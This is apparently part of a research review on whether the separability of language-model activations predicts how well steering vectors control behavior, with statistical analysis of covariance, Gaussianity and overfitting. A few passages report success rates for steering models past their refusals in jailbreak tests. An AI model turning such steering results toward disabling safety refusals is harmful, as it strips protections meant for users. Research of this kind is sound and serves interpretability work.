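Researchers therefore simplify the covariances. Singh and colleagues first reduced the Llama 2 representations of biographies to 768 dimensions. Zhu and Khalili either restrict W to a few directions or shrink each covariance toward one with equal variance in every direction. If the groups have the same total variance, full shrinkage gives the difference in means. CHaRS still assumes equal covariances within each pair of matched clusters, although its inventors criticize the broader form of this assumption.

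Estimating more parameters has sometimes made steering worse. Abdullaev and colleagues tried giving each cluster its own variance in every dimension, while ignoring correlations between dimensions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate in the jailbreaking test fell from 95% to 87% with five clusters and from 91% to 86% with one. They suggest that the data were too limited. Split among five clusters, the 416 harmful training prompts would average only about 83 per cluster.

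Pham and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the difference in means with the LDA direction, estimated from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they steered every token, the success rate fell from 94% to 89% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 92% to 68% in Gemma-2-27B. They too attribute the drop to the small number of samples, although neither study tested this by adding more data.

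The objection is much weaker against measuring spread only along the steering direction, which requires estimating two standard deviations instead of millions of covariances. With 250 roughly normal scores in each group, the standard error of the SD ratio is about 6% if the groups are independent. A ratio of 2.65, as in the dataset with wide negatives, would be easy to detect.

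## The view that separability does not settle control

Measuring the spread of projected scores more accurately is useful only if those scores are related to how the model responds to the vector. Some researchers doubt that they are, because activations can contain a readable signal that has no effect on the model's later choices (*Representation Without Control*, 2026). No description of where the activations lie would reveal this.

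### What later layers do with the vector

A steering vector enters the residual stream at one layer, and every later layer processes the result. Let g be the average gradient of the logit difference m with respect to the activation at that layer, which shows how fast m rises as the activation moves in any direction. For small λ, adding λv changes the average m by about λ g · v, so

steerability ≈ g · v

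Now let s be the root-mean-square standard deviation along v in the original activation units, so that d_a = ‖v‖/s. Substituting gives

steerability ≈ d_a · s · k, where k = g · v / ‖v‖

The product s · k is the change in the logit difference when an activation moves one standard deviation along v. If this product is about the same for all behaviors, d_a ranks them correctly. But k depends on the later layers, and the positions of the activations do not determine it.

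For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The group means differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 0.2 in the second. The later layers use only the second coordinate, and m is three times its value. Along the difference in means, d_a is about 4, but steering at λ = 1 raises m by only 0.6. Doubling the gap in the first coordinate would double d_a and leave the effect of steering at 0.6. A better model of the two distributions would not show which coordinate the later layers use.

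The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* distinguishes three uses of a direction. A researcher can classify activations by their position along it, add or subtract it to change behavior, or remove the activations' component along it to see whether the model needs that component. The index d_a describes only classification.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how later layers change an added vector. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 concepts and their opposites, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming, and used the stories to compute difference-in-means vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, and both add to the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs in layers 9 to 18 typically oppose the concept's final direction, and from layer 19 they reinforce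 it. A vector shrinks before the reinforcement begins if it is added too early, and misses part of the reinforcement if it is added too late.

Scherbakov and colleagues multiplied these effects through the remaining layers to predict how well steering would work at each layer. They used only the model's activations on the stories and fitted nothing to the steering results.

| Model | Layers | First layer where MLPs reinforce the direction | Predicted best layer for steering | Actual best layer | Best layer for reading the concept |
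|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 24 |

Across the layers tested, the prediction had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with a language model judge's scores for how strongly the steered text expressed the concept. The correlations use averages over many concepts at 11 to 15 middle layers per model, so they show which layers to steer but not which concepts steer well.

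Some measures of separability are more informative than others about which layer is best for steering. In Qwen3-8B, a probe that uses the first 128 tokens of a story reaches an AUC of 0.95 at every layer, including layers far from the best one for steering. The signal-to-noise ratio of individual tokens is more informative. In all three models, it peaks (last column of the table) within four layers of the best layer for steering.

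Scherbakov and colleagues also nudged Qwen3-8B's activations along about 1,000 directions. The MLPs shrank a nudge less when activations varied more along its direction, with Spearman correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 at almost all the layers tested. At layer 10, the MLP canceled 19% of a typical nudge along a concept vector and 34% of one along a random direction. This complicates using d_a to predict steerability, because d_a counts variation along the vector as noise. If s and k rise together, two behaviors with the same d_a can differ in steerability. However, the variation they measured includes the gap between a concept and its opposite, so it is not the same as s.

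Later layers can also undo a shift almost completely. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered speech recognition models to reduce errors for particular groups of speakers. In one test on Wav2Vec2, they shifted the activations for male speakers' clips along a probe direction for sex. At the next layer, the share of clips that a probe classified as female rose from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer it was 41%, compared with 40% without steering, and the word error rate rose from 36.8% to 36.9%. Across several configurations, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there ranged from −0.29 to 0.64. However, the steering was meant to reduce errors, and making a clip resemble a female voice more closely does not necessarily make it easier to transcribe.

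### Reading activations with the model's output weights

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) replaces separability with a measure tied to the model's output. It uses the logit lens, which converts an activation from an earlier layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. The measure is the share of prompts on which the correct next token then has the highest logit in the vocabulary. Billa reasons that because the conversion is roughly linear, adding a vector to an activation adds the vector's own logits to the output. Steering should therefore work if those logits favor the target word.

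Billa tested this on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts with the target answer and the rest. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest rise in the target word's probability (Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.91).

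Activations can contain the answer many layers before the logit lens can decode it. Billa trained a small neural network to adjust each activation before converting it to logits. On prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, the adjusted activations in Gemma-2-2B gave the right word 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens never produced the right word before layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had no effect. Billa concludes that the information is present in a nonlinear form that a difference in means cannot use.

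Linear probes using logistic regression were also more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. But steering at the layer with the highest probe accuracy sometimes worked well. It achieved 87% of the best possible steering effect for arithmetic, compared with 40% for geography and 1% for sequences.

None of this tests d_a, because logistic regression need not use the difference in means. A smaller experiment by Billa comes closer, and it favors the rival view. Across layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the separability of the refusal direction had a Spearman correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering. However, Billa tested steering at only eight layers, and both quantities increase with depth.

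Vector length is another possible explanation for Billa's main result. Billa gives lengths for ten concepts in Gemma-2-2B, ranging from 2.4 for natural versus artificial to 149 for arithmetic. Across these ten, the steering effect has a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with length and 0.55 with logit-lens accuracy. Parity (even or odd), for example, had a moderate logit-lens accuracy of 0.27, but steering raised the target word's probability by less than 0.01. Billa attributes the failure to the vector's logits, which ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd". But the parity vector also had a length of only 14, compared with 112 for continents, so the activations for even and odd numbers may have been poorly separated.

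The high correlations also depend partly on concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three, with only 9 to 14 concepts in each model. Logit-lens accuracy was also close to zero on most prompts that the model answered wrongly, so a low score can mean that the model can't do the task.

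Billa's account has a clear counterexample if it is taken as a general rule. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. These vectors worked on some tasks for which the answer could not be decoded with the logit lens. In Llama and Gemma, the answer remained almost as hard to decode after steering, so later layers must have done computation that the logit lens omits. Billa's rule may hold mainly when few layers remain after the steered layer. In Gemma-2-2B, always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79% to 100% of the best effect on Billa's tasks, whereas steering worked best in the middle layers for the behaviors that Hundia and colleagues studied.

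### Why probe and steering directions differ

The direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the difference in means points along (1, 0) and the best linear detector along (1, −0.8). Adding the detector to an activation would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept. The two directions are 39 degrees apart here and can be nearly 90 degrees apart in thousands of dimensions. If steering along a probe direction fails, the failure is weak evidence about d_a along the difference in means.

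A large angle between two directions also does not show that only one of them can steer. For values such as social justice, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained to recognize questions that involve a value with contrast vectors computed by prompting the model to answer with that value in mind. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was only 0.01 to 0.09, yet they steered about equally well. In Llama-3.2-3B, a judge found more emphasis on the target value in the steered answer than in the unsteered one 55.5% of the time with probe directions and 55.2% of the time with contrast vectors. The two also did equally well after subtracting the average effect on other values. These results contradict the paper's description of the probe directions as having no causal effect. Pan and colleagues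 later improved the contrast vectors by correcting for the overlap among them, which is a separate matter from detection.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B-it about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and it often made up an answer. A linear probe distinguished 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. To make the model refuse, they built a direction from its output weights by subtracting the average for words that begin a normal answer from the average for words that begin a refusal. This refusal direction distinguished invented things from real ones with an AUC of only about 0.7.

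For output format, by contrast, a single direction separated answers with code-formatting marks from answers without them, and adding that direction removed the marks every time.

Some of the evidence for a gap is weaker than it looks. Galeone and colleagues built a second detection direction from output weights, using cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which they interpret as a stable signature of the gap. But the word lists behind the two directions overlap: both promote "I" and oppose "The", though they put "It" on opposite sides. If the words' weight vectors were all perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues also show that the cosine does not predict which behaviors can be steered.

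Steering with this detection direction also raised refusals. In a test on 20 invented things, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the detection direction, and 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. A mixture of the two raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a harder set of questions, but Galeone and colleagues did not compare it with either direction alone on those questions, so the test does not show that mixing helped.

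The result for the difference in means is stronger evidence that separability does not settle control. The difference between the mean activations for invented and real things also separated the two groups almost perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. The groups overlapped so little that d_a was probably high. Steering researchers use this kind of vector, so the failure cannot be due to using a probe direction.

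However, the two groups contained questions about invented and real things, whereas a contrastive pair would contain the same question with a refusal and with a made-up answer. A high d_a for the first contrast shows that the model represents whether something exists, but not that later layers use this information in determining whether the model refuses. A researcher therefore has to measure d_a on the behavior to be changed, because a related concept may separate perfectly and still be useless for steering.

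### Weak detection and missing facts

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a more complete failure of steering. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and compared activations on the questions each model answered correctly with those on the questions it got wrong. Steering at several strengths corrected no wrong answers in any model.

Although Roy and colleagues call their vector probe-derived, it is close to an ordinary steering vector. They first reduced the activations to the dimensions that account for 95% of their variance, then took the difference between the class means and mapped it back to the original space. The direction meets the rival view's requirements reasonably well, but the separation does not. The best probe AUC in each model was between 0.58 and 0.73. If the scores were normal, an AUC of 0.73 would correspond to a d_a of only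 about 0.85, and the difference in means probably separated the groups less well than the trained probe did. Someone relying on d_a would have predicted that steering would fail.

The task was also unusually hard for a fixed vector. Each wrong answer needs a different correct fact, so the vector could help only if the model already had that fact and failed to use it. Roy and colleagues added the vector at a single token position, before the answer began, and they note that steering at more positions or layers might work. The rate stayed at exactly zero even when the models' words were sampled partly at random. Such sampling would normally turn some wrong answers into right ones without any steering, so the intervention or the scoring may have had a problem.

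*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a similar failure on medical questions. The correlation between the probe's confidence in an individual case and the effect of steering on that case was −0.002, which is strong evidence against using a probe to choose which answers to steer. It does not contradict using d_a to compare whole behaviors, because that does not involve predicting individual cases. The proposed cause of the failure is that only about 12% of the contrast between the groups was specific to the failure, while the rest overlapped with what the model needed for the task. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Such overlap is also relevant to d_a, because a vector can separate two groups well due to differences that steering should leave alone.

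### Fifty behaviors and no correlation

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is the most direct challenge to separability as a predictor. Bas and Novak built difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures. The correlation between separation and steering performance was −0.045 (Pearson) or −0.122 (Spearman). With 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes the strong positive correlations that Bhattarai and Alhanai found, if both studies measured the same thing.

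Bas and Novak almost certainly did not measure separability in the signal detection sense. They describe their measure in one place as the difference between mean activations and in another as the difference in trait expression between the positive and negative examples, and their discussion refers to the vector's Euclidean norm. The published regression suggests that they used trait scores, which a language model judge gave on a scale from 0 to 100. Its slope of −0.055 and correlation of −0.045 imply that separation varied across behaviors about 0.8 times as much as the steered trait scores did, which is plausible if both were on the same scale. If they did use trait scores, the result shows only that more extreme example texts did not produce better steering.

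None of the three descriptions mentions dividing by the spread, so the result is not direct evidence about d_a. A behavior with a longer vector can have a lower d_a if its activations are more spread out, so vector length and d_a can rank behaviors in opposite orders.

Bas and Novak also used a different outcome, the average trait score after steering rather than the change steering caused, so a trait the model already shows would count as easy to steer. They also used the same layer for every behavior.

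A further result of theirs, which they take as more evidence against separation, actually fits the standardized view. As they added training examples, the raw difference between the groups shrank and steering improved. Random error makes an estimated vector longer on average. With n independent examples in each group, its expected squared length is

‖v‖² (1 + 1/(n · SNR))

where v is the true difference in means. If SNR is 0.02, the estimated vector is typically about 2.4 times too long with 10 examples and 1.2 times too long with 100. Its cosine similarity with the true difference rises from about 0.41 to 0.82. The vector gets shorter because it contains less noise, which is also why it steers better.

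### The remaining disagreement

None of these studies finds a high d_a between texts that show a behavior and texts that don't, and also finds that a vector from the same texts fails to produce the behavior at any layer. They therefore don't contradict the positive correlations that Braun and others found across behaviors. One possible reason for those correlations is that a contrastive pair includes the model's answer. Its vector may therefore be more likely than one from a contrast between types of question to contain something that later layers use to produce the answer.

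The objection is stronger when a researcher is choosing a layer. Moving the vector to an earlier layer changes how much of the network processes it, and d_a does not measure that processing. This could explain why selecting layers by d_a worked poorly for hallucination in Hundia and colleagues' experiments. A better description of the distributions would also be of limited help, since correcting for unequal spread or clusters would leave k unknown.

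A direct test would compute d_a, s and k for the same vectors and check how much s · k varies across behaviors and layers. One backward pass per question gives the gradient needed for k at every layer. If s · k varied little, d_a would be enough for choosing what to steer. If it varied a lot, the researcher could use g · v as the predictor instead, although it is reliable only when steering is weak enough that the model responds roughly linearly.

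## Are the projected activations Gaussian with equal spread?

No published study appears to report both normality and the SD ratio along steering directions across many behaviors and layers, although both are easy to compute from the projected scores. The evidence is a general theorem, some plots of projected scores, and measurements of related quantities, such as single coordinates of an activation. Based on this evidence, the scores are likely to be roughly normal, and equal spread is plausible for multiple-choice pairs, but a steering direction could be an exception.

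### Why most projections look Gaussian

In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian, even if the data are not. Their theorem requires most points to be about equally far from the center of the data, and most pairs of points to lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it.

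For a random direction in a space of p dimensions, the projection of a point at distance r from the center is approximately normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of r/√p. If all the points are equally far from the center, their projections have the same distribution. If the points are also nearly perpendicular to each other, their projections are almost independent, so a histogram of them looks like a sample from one normal distribution. If the distances vary, the histogram mixes normal distributions of different widths and has heavier tails than a single normal distribution.

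The second condition depends on the participation ratio of the activations in one class, tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is their covariance matrix. This ratio is the effective number of dimensions over which the activations vary. Once the class mean is subtracted, two activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√(participation ratio) in absolute value, which is 0.03 for a ratio of 1,000 and 0.32 for a ratio of 10. A model with 4,096 dimensions can have a low participation ratio if a few dimensions contain most of the variance.

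The same reasoning partly supports equal spread. A class's variance along a random direction averages tr(Σ)/p, and stays close to that value when the participation ratio is high. Two classes with the same total variance would then have similar spreads along most directions.

### Why the steering direction may be an exception

The theorem covers most directions, but not all. Diaconis and Freedman were studying projection pursuit, a method that searches for the rare projections in which data show clusters or other structure. The difference in means is also a direction chosen for its structure. When a behavior separates well, the combined scores of the two classes form two peaks along this direction. Normality therefore has to be tested within each class, and even there the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the direction is computed from the data.

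A few extreme dimensions could also dominate the projection. The score κ is a weighted sum of coordinates. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, each adds variance in proportion to its own variance times its squared weight in v. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has ten times the usual standard deviation and ten times the usual weight. It adds 10,000 times as much variance as a typical coordinate, or 71% of the total. If its skewness is 2, like that of an exponential distribution, the skewness of κ is about 1.2. If it supplied only 5% of the variance, the skewness of κ would be 0.02.

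Answer letters can split each class in two, because each activation reflects its letter as well as the behavior. Let b be the difference in activations due to the behavior, and l the difference due to the letter (A minus B). Exactly balanced letters remove l from the steering vector, but randomizing them rarely gives an exact balance. Suppose that 133 of 250 positive examples end in A, which is a typical deviation, and that l is perpendicular to b and three times as long. Then

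v = b + 0.064 l

The examples ending in A and those ending in B form two clusters within each class, and the distance between them on the κ axis is

2 (l · v) / ‖v‖² ≈ 1.1

This is more than half the distance between the class means.

Braun's measurements are consistent with a letter difference of this size. A typical difference between paired activations was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. The part of the difference perpendicular to the vector must therefore be roughly 1.7 to 3.9 times as long as the vector, though the letter accounts for only some of it.

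Letter clusters would widen both classes equally, so the SD ratio would stay at 1. The normal approximation might also stay accurate. For example, if each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.5, the clusters would reduce d_a from 4 to 2.7. The normal formula would then give an AUC of 0.971, compared with a true value of 0.973.

### Measurements of shape

Braun comes closest to measuring the right distribution, with plots of the projected scores of 500 positive and 500 negative examples for selected datasets. Braun described the two classes as similar in shape. This supports equal spread more than normality, since two distributions can have the same shape without being normal. A visual comparison could also miss a moderate difference in spread.

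Braun also plotted the lengths of the differences between paired activations for all 36 datasets. Each distribution was roughly symmetric with one peak, so Braun concluded that complex distributions with several peaks do not explain unreliable steering. But letter clusters cannot be detected from lengths. The difference is about b + l for a pair whose positive example ends in A, and about b − l for a pair with the letters reversed. If b and l are perpendicular, these two vectors are equally long but point in very different directions.

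The most systematic tests are of single coordinates, often called neurons. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations for texts labeled by sentiment, emotion or topic. They rightly examined each coordinate within one label at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, they used up to 2,000 texts per label and kept only those the model classified correctly.

On four of the five datasets, at least 99.8% of the coordinates had distributions within a KS distance of 0.1 from a normal distribution, and on the fifth, 91% did. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so the tails were somewhat heavy. In GPT-2, kurtosis approached 3 in the later layers.

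However, a limit of 0.1 is generous. Two equal normal clusters four standard deviations apart would pass, with a KS distance of 0.099, despite the deep trough between them. Their kurtosis would be only 1.7, which suggests that such clusters were uncommon in these data. Haider and colleagues also report an average skewness close to zero, but this is weak evidence of symmetry because left-skewed and right-skewed coordinates cancel out in the average.

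A projection can be far from normal even when each coordinate looks normal. Suppose the answer letter shifts each of 4,096 independent coordinates by a tenth of its standard deviation. A histogram of any single coordinate would not show two clusters, but along the direction that combines all the shifts, the clusters would be 6.4 standard deviations apart.

*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025), a paper on reducing models' memory use, provides some evidence about learned directions. It plots activations from Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. Most distributions had a single peak and looked roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. The distributions looked more clearly Gaussian for queries, the vectors a model uses to decide which earlier tokens to attend to. The paper treats each query in Llama as a linear function of the activation, so at a given token position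 each number in the query is a projection of the activation onto a learned direction. Such a direction is closer to a steering direction than a single coordinate is. But the plots do not separate examples by class, and Devoto and colleagues needed only a workable approximation.

They also cite earlier work that found Gaussian-like activations before the attention and MLP parts of a layer and more sharply peaked ones inside them. In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) similarly found that GPT-2's residual stream looked approximately Gaussian but the values inside its MLPs did not. Steering vectors usually act on the residual stream, so these results are mildly reassuring for the Gaussian assumption.

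In Zhou and Bordelon's theory, the residual stream stays Gaussian during training with SGD and Muon in the limit of very large networks. This does not hold in general with Adam, and many language models are trained with variants of Adam. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, which makes some coordinate axes special. The theory also describes variation across the coordinates of one activation, whereas κ varies across examples along one direction.

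The strongest evidence against normality comes from *RDQ* (Singh, 2026), a paper on compressing models. Singh tested the residual stream of Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text and reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed a KS test at the 5% level. The paper also lists six layers that passed, which would leave 26 failures. The distribution at layer 23, one of the layers that failed, had two peaks.

These failures may have been small. In a KS test, the p-value depends on the distance between the two distributions multiplied by the square root of the sample size. If the test used 1,000 values, layer 23's p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a distance of 0.057, and layer 7's passing p-value of 0.32 corresponds to 0.030. Layer 23 failed Singh's test, but its distance was under the limit of 0.1 that Haider and colleagues used if the test had more than about 325 values. The text had no classes, so the two peaks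 could come from a difference between kinds of token, which would not exist if the activations were all recorded at answer letters.

The table shows how far each of these distributions is from the distribution of κ across the examples of one class, which is the relevant one here.

| Study | What varies within a distribution | One class at a time? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Examples, along the steering direction | Yes | Plots |
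| Haider and colleagues | Examples, for one coordinate | Yes | KS distance, skewness, kurtosis |
| Devoto and colleagues | Activation and query values on general text | No | Plots with a fitted normal curve |
| Zhou and Bordelon | Coordinates, for a given input | No | Plots and theory |
| Singh | Residual-stream values at one layer | No | KS p-values |

### Measurements of spread

Multiple-choice pairs have a built-in tendency toward equal spread, because both examples in a pair share a prompt. Let m be the midpoint of a pair's two scores and δ the positive score minus the negative one. The scores are then m + δ/2 and m − δ/2, and the difference between the class variances is

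σ₊² − σ₋² = 2 Cov(m, δ)

The spreads are therefore equal if the gap within a pair is unrelated to the pair's midpoint. When prompts shift both scores in a pair together, the shifts add the same variance to each class. The spreads differ if, for example, prompts that raise both scores also produce larger gaps.

Free-text pairs have less of this protection because the two responses can differ by much more than one token. If a model's refusals mostly use the same few phrases and its other answers vary widely, the refusals will probably have the narrower spread.

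A comparison of different texts found large differences in covariance. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, used 100 sentences per class, averaged each sentence's activations at the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, and reduced them to 50 dimensions. They divided the size of the difference between the two covariance matrices by the average size of the matrices:

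F̃ = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / (½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖))

Here the norm ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Σ. F̃ is 0 when the two matrices are identical, and √2 (about 1.41) when they have equal norms and the two classes vary in entirely separate dimensions.

| Classes | F̃, GPT-OSS-20B | F̃, BERT-large | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.24 | 1.27 | Both below 0.001 |
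| Information security and theory of computation | 1.27 | 1.20 | Both below 0.001 |
| Hateful and other election tweets | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.025 and 0.130 |

The p-values come from shuffling the class labels, which can exaggerate the evidence when the class means differ. Each shuffled group contains both topics, so the distance between the topics adds the same variance to both groups and makes their covariances look more alike. Subtracting each class's mean first would avoid this, but Ponde and colleagues do not describe doing so. The covariance differences in the academic data are still too large to be sampling error, which would give an F̃ of at most about 0.8 with 100 Gaussian examples per class in 50 dimensions. For the tweets, sampling error could account for the whole F̃ value.

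The tweets resemble contrastive pairs more than the academic sentences do, because both classes came from the same platform and period. The two tweet classes also had the most similar covariances. However, the models barely separated hateful tweets from the others, so the result is weak evidence about a behavior that separates well. F̃ also describes all 50 dimensions together, so it doesn't determine whether two classes have equal spread along the steering direction, even if their covariances are similar.

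Other steering results do not fill this gap. Bhattarai and Alhanai use a signal-to-noise ratio that adds the variances of the two classes, so readers cannot recover the ratio of the two variances from it.

### Slopes from answer probabilities

The only published SD ratios for language models from signal detection analysis are for the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, not for projected activations. Cacioli's March 2026 paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a z-ROC slope below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, which would mean that correct answers had the wider spread. At a temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

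That pattern did not hold when Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalyzed largely the same data in July, using eight bins with about equal numbers of answers instead of 20 bins of equal width. The reanalysis also corrected the scoring, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The table shows the slopes for trivia questions at a temperature of 1.

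| Model | March | New bins, old scoring | New bins, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B (base model) | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | not tested | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Most of the change came with the new bins. For the base model, the revised slope reverses which group has the wider spread. The March paper already contained a hint of this reversal. Fitting two normal distributions directly to the base model's data gave an SD ratio of 1.17, compared with a slope of 0.78, so the normal model fit poorly.

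Cacioli treats the nearly straight z-ROC plots as support for the Gaussian model. This support is weak because z(H) and z(F) both rise as the cutoff falls, so a straight line can closely fit even a somewhat curved plot. An average log-probability also cannot exceed zero, which compresses the scores of very confident answers. Projected scores have no such ceiling and need no bins. These slopes show that unequal spread can occur in language model data and that the estimate can depend heavily on the method, but they are not a basis for predicting the SD ratio for activations.

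### How to test the assumptions

A proper test uses κ scores from examples that did not contribute to the steering vector, and it treats the positive and negative classes separately. For multiple-choice data, the researcher should also compare the mean scores of examples ending in A and examples ending in B within each class. The letters are known, so this comparison shows whether scores cluster by letter, and the researcher doesn't have to look for peaks in a histogram.

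The size of a deviation from a Gaussian matters more than its p-value, which also depends on sample size. Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 4, and its KS distance from a normal distribution with the same variance is only 0.016. A sample of 250 scores from it would usually pass a KS test, while a sample of 10,000 would usually fail. Testing 36 behaviors at 32 layers would also give 1,152 results per class, and about 58 would fail at the 5% level by chance even if every distribution were Gaussian.

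Reporting the statistics themselves is more informative. The table gives the range that would contain about 95% of estimates if the scores were normal, the spreads were equal and the two classes were independent.

| Statistic | 250 scores per class | 1,000 scores per class |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness | −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Kurtosis | 2.5 to 3.7 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| KS distance from a fitted normal distribution | up to 0.06 | up to 0.03 |
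| SD ratio | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

With 250 normally distributed scores per class, the data determine the SD ratio to within about 13%, which is precise enough for judging steering. For example, suppose d_a is 2, the true SD ratio is 1.13, and the midpoint between the class means decides the model's answer. Steering at λ = 1 would leave 17% of the negative examples on the wrong side of the midpoint, compared with 16% if the spreads were equal.

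Heavy tails make the ratio less certain. If the kurtosis is 6 in both classes, the margin grows from 13% to about 22%, so the researcher should resample the data to estimate the margin instead of using the normal formula.

Contrastive pairs usually make it more certain. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the logarithm of the SD ratio is about

√((1 − ρ²)/n)

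where n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 8%. The matching significance test, named after Pitman and Morgan, checks whether the sum of a pair's scores is correlated with their difference. This is the condition for equal spread derived above. When resampling, the researcher should draw whole pairs to preserve the correlation.

Comparing d_a with √2 · z(AUC) on the same held-out scores shows whether a departure from normality affects the measured separation. The comparison cannot detect unequal spread, because the two quantities are equal for any two normal distributions, whatever their SD ratio.

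## Separation created by fitting the direction to the same data

In signal detection theory, the evidence exists before anyone measures how well it separates signal from noise. An airport officer's impression of a bag, for example, does not depend on the analyst who later computes d′. But steering researchers construct their scores. Braun computes a steering vector from a set of activations, projects the same activations onto it, and computes d_a from the result, as do Hundia and colleagues.

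Fitting a direction to the same data used to measure separation makes groups look separated even when they are not. If a researcher splits one set of activations into two groups at random, the group averages still differ slightly by chance. The vector between the averages points along this chance difference, so the groups look separated along it. Replacing d_a with AUC, the KS statistic or the overlap coefficient does not help, because all of them are computed from the same scores.

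### The size of the inflation

Suppose the two classes have the same mean and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the researcher has n independent examples of each. Each class average has a random error with covariance Σ/n. The estimated vector v̂ is the difference between the two averages, so it consists entirely of error, and its expected squared length is

‖v̂‖² ≈ 2 tr(Σ)/n

Both class averages lie on the line along v̂, so the distance between them on that line is the full length of v̂. The variance of the scores along the same line is v̂ᵀΣv̂/‖v̂‖². The numerator averages 2 tr(Σ²)/n, which gives

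variance along v̂ ≈ tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)

Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives the participation ratio, PR = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), multiplied by 2/n:

d_a ≈ √(2 · PR/n)

If both classes are drawn from the same distribution, with 250 examples each, d_a is still about 0.6 when the participation ratio is 50. When all 4,096 dimensions vary equally, d_a is 5.7 and the AUC rounds to 1.000.

Hai and Li checked this kind of inflation on artificial data with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and a true separation of zero. The naive estimate was 3.24. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, so the relevant participation ratio is about 768. If the 300 examples were split evenly between the classes, the formula gives √(2 · 768/150), or 3.20.

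A real difference between the classes does not remove the inflation. If the true separation is d, and the activations vary about as much along the true direction as along the error, then

d_a on the training data ≈ √(d² + 2 · PR/n)

d_a on new data ≈ d² / √(d² + 2 · PR/n)

The value on new data is below d because the error tilts the vector away from the true direction. The table uses 250 independent examples per class. The last column is the share of new examples that the sign of κ classifies correctly.

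| Participation ratio | Training d_a, true value 0 | Training d_a, true value 2 | d_a on new data, true value 2 | Correct by sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 4,096 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 63% |

### How many dimensions count

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if they all vary equally, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses it to count how many directions the residual stream varies along at each layer.

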